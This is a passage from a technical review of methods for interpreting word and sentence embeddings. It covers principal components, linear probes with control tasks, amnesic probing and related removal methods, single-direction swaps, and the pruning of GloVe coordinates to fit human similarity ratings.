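Some leading components track something other than meaning. In *All-but-the-Top* (2017), Mu and Viswanath found that the top two components of word vectors largely reflect how common each word is. They subtract the average vector and then remove the first few components, and they report consistent improvements. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that removing frequency should bring similarity scores closer to human ratings, because frequency arguably has nothing to do with what a word means.

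As with whitening, explaining the scores after removing a component doesn't explain the original scores. Suppose two words are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the first number reflects frequency and the second reflects meaning. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both words are common. Removing the frequency component changes the score to −1, which may be more sensible.

The first component in Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia model consisted of names and didn't obviously reflect frequency. This may be because their training reduced the weight of very common words, or because they kept only the 10,000 most frequent words. Researchers should still check leading components against word counts before giving them a semantic label.

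At the other end of the ranking, low-variance directions are often unimportant. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, studied models that place images and captions in the same space. In one version of CLIP, a widely used example, they classed the 164 lowest-variance directions out of 768 as noise. They then used the model to label photographs and measured how often the right label was among its top five. Removing the 164 directions lowered this figure only from 91.2% to 91.1%, while removing 164 random directions lowered it to 89.3%. In a larger model, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, removing 405 of the 1,024 directions lowered it from 89.0% to 88.4%.

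These results support using variance as a guide, at least for deciding what to drop. But variance depends on the sample, so a direction can look like noise simply because the sample contains little that varies along it. Most of the images that scored highest on CLIP's noise directions were placeholders for missing pictures. When the researchers calculated image variance from ImageNet alone, which predates many Marvel films, images related to those films scored highest instead.

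### Equal importance, unequal variance

The clearest evidence against equating variance with importance comes from networks trained on tasks that researchers designed. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a certain entry was 1, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other entries were 1. After training, the network answered both correctly every time on new lists.

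*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the answers, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for only around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. Anyone who looked only at the plot would conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

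Both features affected the output. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers shifted each vector by the typical difference between lists with and without a feature. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every list without affecting its other answer, unless the shift was extremely large. A smaller shift was enough for the hard feature because its two values were closer together. With only the first two principal components, the network still answered perfectly about the easy feature, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until the researchers kept at least four.

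The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and partly because there are several ways to work out whether a sum is odd, so the relevant information spreads over more directions. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the examples also got less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. But in one type of image network, shape got more variance than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

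How far this applies to embeddings depends on how the vector is used. Suppose a network records the easy feature as 3 or −3 and the hard feature as 1 or −1. The easy feature then has 90% of the variance, but a final layer that uses only the sign of each number can recover both equally well. Cosine similarity has no such layer to correct for the difference in scale. If two words score s and t on a component, the component contributes st to their dot product. For two words drawn at random from a centred vocabulary, the standard deviation of this product equals the component's variance. A component with 50% of the variance therefore typically contributes ten times as much as one with 5%. In the six-word example, "living" has 87.5% of the variance but accounts for 98% of the variance of dot products between random pairs.

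So for similarity scores across a whole vocabulary, variance is a good measure of importance, and if anything it understates how much the leading components dominate. But people want explanations of close cases, and rarely of why a wolf is more like a dog than a table. In close cases, the candidates usually have similar scores on the large components, so differences on the small ones determine the ranking. When a model answers in words, it applies learned weights to its internal vectors, so a feature with 5% of the variance could determine the answer completely. The result from the controlled network is more directly relevant to these answers.

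### Where simplified models stop working

Dropping components can also produce an explanation that works on familiar examples and fails on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete sequences of nested brackets. The training sequences used 20 kinds of bracket and had up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does this by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second.

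The researchers used a close relative of PCA to reduce the keys and queries to their leading directions. With four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, it did poorly on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels of nesting that the original handled well. The leading directions seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level, which were usually enough for familiar sequences.

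Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that predict the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified models matched the originals more closely on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest for predictions that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component that does this copying reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding text contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

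Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When the researchers forced the bracket model to attend only to the token with the highest score, it behaved like the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one part of each at a time, so their percentages don't apply to sentence embeddings. Bracket matching is also unusually sensitive, because attending to the wrong token can make the whole answer wrong, whereas dropping a small component changes a cosine only a little. Rankings can be as sensitive as bracket matching, though, since a tiny change in two scores can change which document comes first. The dependence on the sample also applies to sentence embeddings. PCA on news articles finds the directions along which news articles vary, and a component that hardly matters there may separate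 two clauses in a contract.

### When it is safe to drop components

Five principal components are a simplification, but like the ideal gas law, they can still explain something if the researcher knows roughly when they fail. In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues similarly argue that PCA gives an incomplete analysis but not a wrong one, because the easy feature it finds does help determine the network's output. They also warn against ignoring variance, because many low-variance directions are noise. In their network with two answers, only two dimensions of the last layer affected the output.

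Researchers usually test only the components they have already found, so testing whether those components affect the output isn't enough to show that an explanation is complete. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from the behaviour. If changing the leading components never affects some of the model's answers, those answers must depend on something else. Friedman and colleagues suggest that computing the components from a wider range of examples might narrow the gap in some cases, though weakly represented features could still be left out.

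A researcher can limit how much dropping components changes a similarity score. If two centred vectors are scaled to length one and the kept components hold at least 95% of each vector's squared length, the dropped components can change the dot product by at most √0.05 × √0.05, or 0.05. So if one document scores more than 0.1 higher than another for the same query on the kept components, the dropped ones can't reverse their order. Researchers can apply the same check to new texts by measuring how much of each new vector's squared length the kept components hold.

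Five components of a 300-number embedding will often hold much less than 95%. At 40%, the dropped components could move the score by up to 0.6, so the guarantee is nearly useless. The researcher then has to compare the full and shortened scores on the kinds of text the explanation is meant to cover, and report which kinds those were. Typed answers have no such simple limit even at 95%, because the model may weight the dropped components heavily.

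## Probes: what can be read out and what the model uses

Researchers name principal components after finding them, but to train a probe they must first choose a property, such as how dangerous things are. The probe is a simple model trained to predict that property from embeddings. If it predicts well for words outside the training set, researchers can read the property from the vectors, even if it accounts for very little of their variance.

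A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h is the embedding and ŷ is the predicted value. Training sets the weights w and the constant b to keep the errors small.

Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers. The first is the word's danger plus its frequency, and the second is its frequency alone. Danger and frequency each average zero across words.

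| Word | Danger | Frequency | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) |
| house | −1 | 2 | (1, 2) |
| cobra | 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) |
| teapot | −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) |

Neither number measures danger by itself. The first, for example, is higher for "house" than for "cobra". A probe with weights of 1 and −1 recovers danger exactly by subtracting the second number from the first.

### Predicting human ratings

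Many studies of this kind use ratings that Binder and colleagues collected in 2016. They divided human experience into 14 domains, such as vision, hearing, space and emotion, and then into 65 features for which neuroscientists had described specialised processing in the brain. Online workers rated 535 English words from 0 to 6 on each feature. "Dog" averaged 5.35 for vision and 0.35 for cognition, while "love" averaged 0.79 for vision and 4.52 for cognition.

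In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict these ratings from ten kinds of embedding. Ordinary regression would need at least 300 weights per feature, and with only 534 usable words it would largely fit noise. So they used partial least squares regression, which finds the direction in the embedding space that varies most closely with some combination of the ratings, then the next such direction, and so on. The probe predicts all 65 ratings from a word's position along the first 30 directions. They tested the probe by leaving out one word at a time, training on the rest and predicting the missing word's ratings.

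They measured how well the predictions for each feature correlated with the human ratings across words. They also checked how often a word's human ratings were among the ten sets closest to its predicted ones.

| Embedding | Average correlation per feature | Right word in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.69 | 58% |
| word2vec, trained on nearby words | 0.74 | 64% |
| word2vec, trained on grammatical contexts | 0.77 | 74% |
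| BERT | 0.77 | 76% |
| Random vectors | −0.01 | 1% |

The probes were best at cognitive, causal and social features, and at taste. They were worse at most other bodily senses and at space and time. Utsumi (2018) had found a similar pattern in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*. This is probably because people learn about abstract things largely through language, but learn how heavy or rough things are by handling them.

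The pattern has many exceptions. Colour, shape, movement, loudness and music were all fairly easy to predict, as were landmarks and paths. "Fast" was much easier than "slow", and the embeddings hardly seemed to distinguish "bright" from "dark". BERT was no different from the older embeddings in the kinds of feature it captured, even though its vectors are contextual. (The researchers averaged each word's vectors over 1,000 sentences.)

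More complex probes don't necessarily do better. Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, predicted the same ratings from BERT using a linear probe and a network with four hidden layers. The linear probe was typically off by about 0.75 points on the six-point scale, and the network by about 0.83.

Oda and colleagues then used the linear probe to describe how words had changed. Between the 1910s and the 2000s, "terrific" rose on "pleasant" and "happy" and fell on "harm" and "fearful". They also ranked 37 words by how much their meanings had shifted since the early 19th century. The rankings correlated with human judgements at 0.667 with the 65 predicted features and at 0.645 with BERT's 768 numbers. The 65 features seem to have been sufficient for this one judgement, although 37 words is a small sample.

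Probes generally cover only part of an embedding space. Chersoni and colleagues' probe uses only 30 directions of a 300-dimensional GloVe space, so it predicts identical ratings for two words that differ only along the other 270, even though their GloVe vectors may be far apart.

Using a second classifier to explain the first can also mislead. Chersoni and colleagues trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate nouns using vectors from FastText, a variant of word2vec, and it was right 98% of the time. To find out why, they trained a second classifier on the 65 predicted ratings. Its most important features were, plausibly, "face", "body", "human", "speech" and "biomotion". But these features explain only the second classifier's decisions, and the first may have relied on other information in the vectors.

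### Held-out words with close neighbours

Testing a probe by leaving out one word at a time makes it look better than it is. The rated words include 126 nouns for living things and 130 for artefacts, so most left-out words still have similar words in the training set. If an embedding records only whether something is a food, a taste probe trained on the other five words predicts the average rating of the remaining foods for a left-out food, and of the remaining objects for a left-out object.

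| Word | Taste rating (invented) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 5 | 5.75 |
| bread | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| cheese | 6 | 5.25 |
| hammer, chair, lamp | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between ratings and predictions is 0.74, about as high as for the real embeddings. But the probe puts the three foods in exactly the wrong order, and the only information about taste in the embedding is which things are edible.

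Researchers could detect this by calculating the correlation within each category. For features such as weight, which vary within every category, they could also hold out a whole category. Oda and colleagues held out a tenth of the words at a time, but if those words were chosen at random, most of them would still have related words in the training set.

### From readable to used

People who use probes to explain a model's judgements rely on an argument with several steps:

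1. A probe predicts people's danger ratings from the model's vectors.
2. So the vectors contain information about danger.
3. So the model represents danger along the direction the probe found.
4. So the model uses danger when it judges that a wolf is more like a cobra than a lamb.

The inference from 1 to 2 fails if the probe has memorised the answers. The inference to 3 fails if the probe relies on something that is only correlated with danger. For example, if most of the dangerous things in the sample are animals, a probe that detects animals will score well.

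Even an accurate probe's weights may not point in the direction along which only danger changes. In the four-word example, the weights are (1, −1), but "fire" and "house", which differ only in danger, are separated by (2, 0). Adding (1, −1) to "house" gives (2, 1), which makes it as dangerous as "fire" but less frequent.

Step 4 is safer when the judgement is a cosine, which depends on nearly every direction in the embedding, than when the model answers in words, because that answer may not depend on the danger direction at all.

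### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe is memorising. They trained probes to label words in sentences with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from the language model ELMo. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

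| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good on the real labels. But the large network can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

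Selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first, at 96.6%, but its accuracy on the random labels was only 65.2%, so its selectivity was 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for, which helps the probe memorise the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Its method, which prompts the model for the labels, got 74.5% of the random ones right. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had suggested it was the most selective.

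For numerical ratings, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct values to create a control task and calculates

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / error on the control task)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than on shuffled values, and 1 means it makes no errors. Chersoni and colleagues used random vectors as a similar baseline. The mean squared error was 0.15 for BERT and 0.30 for random vectors, so BERT's corresponding score is 0.5.

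A probe's control has to account for the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes for two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that predict which internal vectors from a chain of reasoning will help the model when copied into a run without the reasoning. Vectors from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. The researchers therefore created controls by shuffling the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

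### Information the task doesn't need

High selectivity supports the claim that the vectors contain the property, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

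For a network that averages its vectors across the sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% when it might have helped. Guessing would score 50%. For the other networks, the difference was at most a couple of points. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors the networks had started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the networks on the full set of pairs but replaced GloVe with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In a separate artificial test, a probe could detect a property in the networks well above chance even though the property was noise for the task. A probe can therefore find a property that the network inherited from its word vectors or picked up by accident.

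### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model's output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT's final vectors, which it uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used from every vector, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

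BERT could see the words it was predicting in the main version of the test, so it started with an accuracy of about 94%.

| Property | Probe's accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
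| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes can locate the start of a phrase quite accurately, but removing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, however, its accuracy fell by 0.8 points after they removed information about where phrases start, and by 1.5 points after they removed information about where phrases end. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to some extent, though much less than the probes' accuracy might suggest.

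The result for grammatical role is harder to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and deleting that many random directions is nearly as harmful. The four-word example shows how removing one property can take so many deletions.

| Word | Original | Probe's direction deleted | Difference in averages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
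| house | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| cobra | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) |
| teapot | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) |

After the first deletion, the words lie on a line where a second probe can still classify three of the four correctly. Deleting that line as well leaves nothing, so a model that used only frequency would fail completely, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using danger.

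The last column uses the averages of the two groups instead. The dangerous words average (1, 0) and the safe ones (−1, 0), so the averages differ only in the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate removes danger in one step and leaves frequency intact.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with this method, called mean projection, and with LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Each method needed only 41 directions to remove grammatical role, one for each category.

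| Method | BERT after removing grammatical role | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

In this replication, repeated probing did less damage than random deletion, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The newer methods suggest that BERT uses them, but accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points instead of the original 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also supplied the correct grammatical roles as extra input and retrained part of the model. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after the newer methods but only 87% after repeated probing, which had also removed other useful information.

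Even the newer methods can remove too much or too little. Deleting information about danger may also delete some correlated information, such as whether a word names an animal, and a network with hidden layers may still recover information about danger that a linear probe can't.

### Subtracting meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. To approximate a sentence's meaning, they translated it into six languages and averaged the translations' vectors. To approximate its syntax, they averaged other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. "We can barely see the stars", for example, matches "We must carefully observe the rules". They then removed the part of each sentence's vector x that pointed along its average t:

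x − (x · t / |t|²) t

The researchers tested the result by checking how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences with the highest cosine similarity to it, and by using a linear probe to identify the sequence of parts of speech. The table gives the best layer's result for each test.

| What they removed | Paraphrase in the top three | Syntax identified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
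| The sentence's meaning average | 66% | 85% |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 83% | 85% |
| The sentence's syntax average | 90% | 10% |
| Another sentence's syntax average | 85% | 81% |

The paraphrase test is a similarity judgement, so these results are direct evidence of what the cosine depends on. Removing syntax improved results on the test, presumably because paraphrases usually differ in structure. But it made paraphrases less similar on a measure that compares the nearest neighbours of two sets of sentences, so the separation isn't complete.

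Removing the meaning average should have some effect, because the average of six translations probably points in nearly the same direction as the paraphrase. More surprisingly, the model still found the paraphrase 66% of the time, so much of what makes two sentences similar must lie outside that one direction. In the middle layers, the meaning and syntax averages together account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length.

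The averages also differ for every sentence. They help separate meaning from syntax, but they don't show which aspects of meaning two sentences share. The experiment covers sentences of up to ten words, and Acevedo and colleagues didn't remove anything while the model was generating text, so they didn't test its written answers.

### Swapping one direction

Researchers can also replace a property's value with the value from another input, instead of deleting the property. This comes closer to Woodward's idea of an intervention, because they can check whether the output changes as they would expect from the property's name. For example, if a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", they can copy some of the model's internal numbers from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and see whether "Rome" becomes "Paris".

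To swap only one direction v, of length one, they change the second run's vector h₂ to

h₂ + (v · h₁ − v · h₂) v

where h₁ is the vector from the first run. A method called distributed alignment search trains v so that the swap has the intended effect.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can work even when the model doesn't normally use the direction. In their example, a tiny network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in values from a run on 5.

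| Swap | Three numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two swaps have the same effect, but only the third number normally carries the input to the output. The two runs also differ in the first number, which is disconnected from the output. The swap along (1, 1, 0) transfers part of that difference to the second number, which is normally dormant.

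Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. In the prompt, Mary and John went shopping and John gave a bottle of milk to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". The researchers tried to make it prefer "John" by swapping in values from a sentence with the names in the other order. The table shows how much each swap reduced GPT-2's average preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name.

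| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All of one layer's hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| One trained direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One trained direction in the running total of all layers so far | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping all the hidden units slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping a single direction in them weakened it considerably. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the running total passed further checks, and GPT-2 does seem to use it.

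Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the researchers behind distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to the third number in the tiny network, which everyone agrees is genuine. Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, because twice −1 plus 2 is zero, so part of the third number's direction also counts as disconnected. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the right answer. Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information.

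They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the direction in the hidden units changed the answer only 4.2% of the time. Preference for the right name can fall by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, if the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. They add that researchers should train a direction on many examples and test it on new ones, whereas Makelov and colleagues' separate experiment on factual knowledge trained each direction on a single pair of facts.

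Wu and colleagues are right that a direction isn't necessarily spurious just because it loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. But Makelov and colleagues' warning still matters when explaining an answer the model has already given. Swapping all the hidden units in that layer didn't push GPT-2 towards "John", so there is little reason to think the layer made it choose "Mary", even if a swap along one direction can weaken that choice.

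## Features selected to fit human similarity ratings

A probe predicts people's ratings from an embedding without changing it. Researchers can also delete some of the embedding's coordinates so that its similarity scores agree better with people's, and then name the coordinates that remain. Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*. They write that the method gives "the model itself a tool to justify its semantic 'beliefs'". That is true only if the remaining coordinates describe the model's judgements and not just people's.

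### Deleting coordinates that disagree with people

The ratings came from a 2020 study by Richie and Bhatia. In total, 365 people in the US rated the similarity of word pairs within eight categories, such as birds and vehicles, with around 20 to 30 words in each. Staying within a category avoids pairs like "chair" and "carpenter", which people may rate by association. For the model's similarities, Flechas Manrique and colleagues correlated the words' 300-number GloVe vectors. This is the same as taking the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average. They then pruned the vectors, as Tarigopula and others had done for image networks:

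1. Compute the rank correlation between the model's similarities and people's ratings, using all 300 coordinates.
2. Remove each coordinate in turn and recompute the correlation. The more it falls, the more important the coordinate.
3. Start again with no coordinates and add them back one at a time, most important first.
4. Keep the set that gave the highest correlation.

Suppose a model represents three vehicles with three labelled numbers. The numbers are invented, and every vector has a length of 7.

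| Word | driven | two-wheeled | light |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorcycle | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| car | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| bicycle | −6 | 2 | 3 |

People say that a motorcycle is more like a bicycle than like a car, and that a car and a bicycle are the least alike. The model puts the motorcycle closer to the car.

| Pair | People's order | Cosine | Cosine without "driven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorcycle, bicycle | 1 | −0.49 | 0.92 |
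| motorcycle, car | 2 | 0.49 | −0.92 |
| car, bicycle | 3 | −1 | −1 |

With all three coordinates, the rank correlation is 0.5. Removing "two-wheeled" or "light" leaves it at 0.5, but removing "driven" raises it to 1. The algorithm therefore ranks "driven" last and drops it.

Flechas Manrique and colleagues tested the method on real words by leaving out one word at a time. They chose the coordinates using only pairs without that word, then measured the fit on the pairs that included it.

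| Category | Fit with all 300 | Fit after pruning | Coordinates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.46 | 0.63 | 121 |
| Clothing | 0.37 | 0.52 | 84 |
| Vegetables | 0.30 | 0.45 | 58 |
| Sports | 0.40 | 0.52 | 101 |
| Vehicles | 0.66 | 0.74 | 131 |
| Fruit | 0.38 | 0.42 | 88 |
| Birds | 0.20 | 0.37 | 58 |
| Professions | 0.45 | 0.57 | 102 |

The gain was statistically significant for every category except fruit. The tests probably overstate the significance a little, because they treat the left-out words as independent even though each pair is counted twice, once for each word. Still, gains of 0.15 or more on held-out pairs in four categories are substantial, and they come from keeping roughly 20% to 40% of the coordinates.

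### Whose judgements the pruned set describes

These gains are also a problem for the claim about the model's "beliefs". The fit depends only on the order in which the model ranks the pairs, so pruning can improve the fit only by changing that order. Every gain in the table therefore comes from changing the model's judgements.

In the invented example, someone might say that a motorcycle is like a bicycle because both are light and have two wheels. That reason explains the people's ratings and the pruned model's scores. But the original model scores the motorcycle as more like the car because both are driven, a feature that pruning removed.

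Something similar seems to have happened with the real vehicles. When Flechas Manrique and colleagues looked for words associated with the main way the vehicle vectors differ, they found "drive", "driver", "driving" and other forms of the verb in the full embedding, but these words no longer stood out after pruning. The researchers think pruning removes driving because people don't rely on it much when they compare vehicles, even though it may be central to how texts describe them. If they are right, the deleted dimension is one that GloVe's own judgements depend on. They conclude that the pruned embeddings model human knowledge in a way that "diverges from the AI system's own internal organization of the domain", so it is hard to see how the remaining dimensions could justify the system's beliefs.

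In *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling*, Bao and Hasson (2024) pruned the GloVe embedding separately to fit verb similarity ratings from 24 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people. The ratings covered seven kinds of verb, including verbs of motion, touch and sound. For motion verbs, pruning kept 57 coordinates for the blind group and 32 for the sighted group. From differences like these, Bao and Hasson conclude that blind people associate motion verbs more strongly with social and cognitive meanings. Because both sets of coordinates came from the same embedding, the differences between them can only come from differences between the two groups of people.

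This is a reasonable use of pruning, and the group describes its aim this way in later papers. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) uses pruning to find which parts of an image matter when people compare pictures. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) report in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* that pruning image models to fit human judgements selects different features for different categories.

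A pruned set could meet the right-target condition if a product used the pruned vectors. For example, if a search engine ranked documents by the 121 coordinates kept for furniture, those coordinates would explain its rankings. Otherwise, a researcher would have to show that the pruned and full embeddings give the same judgement, and a better fit to human similarity ratings can't establish that.

### How the components got their names

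GloVe's coordinates have no labels, so keeping 121 of them doesn't produce a readable explanation. To get one, Flechas Manrique and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each category's pruned vectors and took the first component. They interpreted it using words that occur near the category's members, rather than the members themselves. For every word in a sample of Wikipedia, they measured how much more often than chance it occurred within two words of each member, and they kept the word if these measurements correlated with the members' scores on the component.

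For sports, the scores separate typical team sports from running, walking and ballet. The associated words include "european", "women's", "international", "federation" and "championship". The researchers conclude that people distinguish sports by how international and gender-inclusive they are. "Organised competition" would fit the list about as well, since articles about championships often say whether they are for men or women and which continent they cover. The words come from Wikipedia, not from the study's participants, whose ratings only determined which coordinates were kept.

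The statistical evidence for the names is also weak. A word counted if its rank correlation with the scores had a p value below 0.05. With 20 category members, a correlation of about 0.45 is enough, and one in 20 unrelated words will pass by chance. The table shows how many words passed for five of the categories.

| Category | Pruned | Full | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 92 | 127 | 88 |
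| Sports | 92 | 99 | 58 |
| Furniture | 45 | 23 | 19 |
| Vehicles | 22 | 44 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The vocabulary for vehicles had 18,146 words before the researchers removed rare words, names, numbers and words with too little data. If 440 words remained, 22 would pass by chance, the same number that passed for the pruned vehicles. Six of those that passed are forms of "drive". They make a coherent theme, but they tend to pass or fail together because they occur in similar contexts, so they are closer to one chance result than to six separate ones.

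For both professions and sports, the lists from before and after pruning share many words, which suggests that pruning changed their first components little. The names may therefore describe the original GloVe too. For vehicles, the two lists share no words, so the first components probably differ a good deal. Driving could have moved to the second component rather than disappeared, but Flechas Manrique and colleagues didn't examine that component and left the question for later work.

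They also named the components using coordinates chosen to fit all the ratings, with no words held out. Bao and Hasson's results show how much this can overstate a pruned set's match to human ratings. For verbs such as "buzz" and "beep", the correlation with sighted people's ratings was 0.64 on the pairs used for pruning and 0.06 on held-out pairs. A component from such a set could get a sensible name even though the set doesn't predict how people compare new verbs.

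### Probing the kept coordinates

Flechas Manrique and colleagues also interpreted the pruned sets by training probes on the 60 highest-ranked coordinates from each category to predict the Binder ratings. The coordinates for professions gave the best predictions in seven of the 14 areas, including cognition, emotion and social features. Those for fruit and vegetables were best at predicting taste ratings, and those for vehicles and sports were best for movement.

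The taste result is the most persuasive. If the eight sets were ranked at random, fruit and vegetables would take the top two places only one time in 28. Other results are less persuasive, because some set has to come first in each of the 14 areas, and one can think of a reason for most winners afterwards. For example, clothing did best on smell, and the researchers suggest that this may be because the words differ in material, such as wool and leather.

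The probe and the human ratings also involve different comparisons. As in the earlier example with apples and hammers, a taste probe can do fairly well just by separating foods from everything else. Every vegetable is a food, so that distinction can't explain why people think a carrot is more similar to a parsnip than to a lettuce.

### Overlap expected by chance

Flechas Manrique and colleagues also report that pruning keeps different coordinates for different categories, which they take as a sign that the method picks up distinct meanings. They measured the overlap between pairs of sets with the Dice coefficient (twice the number of shared coordinates divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes) and found values that were "low across the board".

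Random sets have low coefficients too. If one set contains a fraction p of the 300 coordinates and the other a fraction q, they will share 300pq coordinates on average, so the expected coefficient is

2 × 300pq / (300p + 300q) = 2pq / (p + q)

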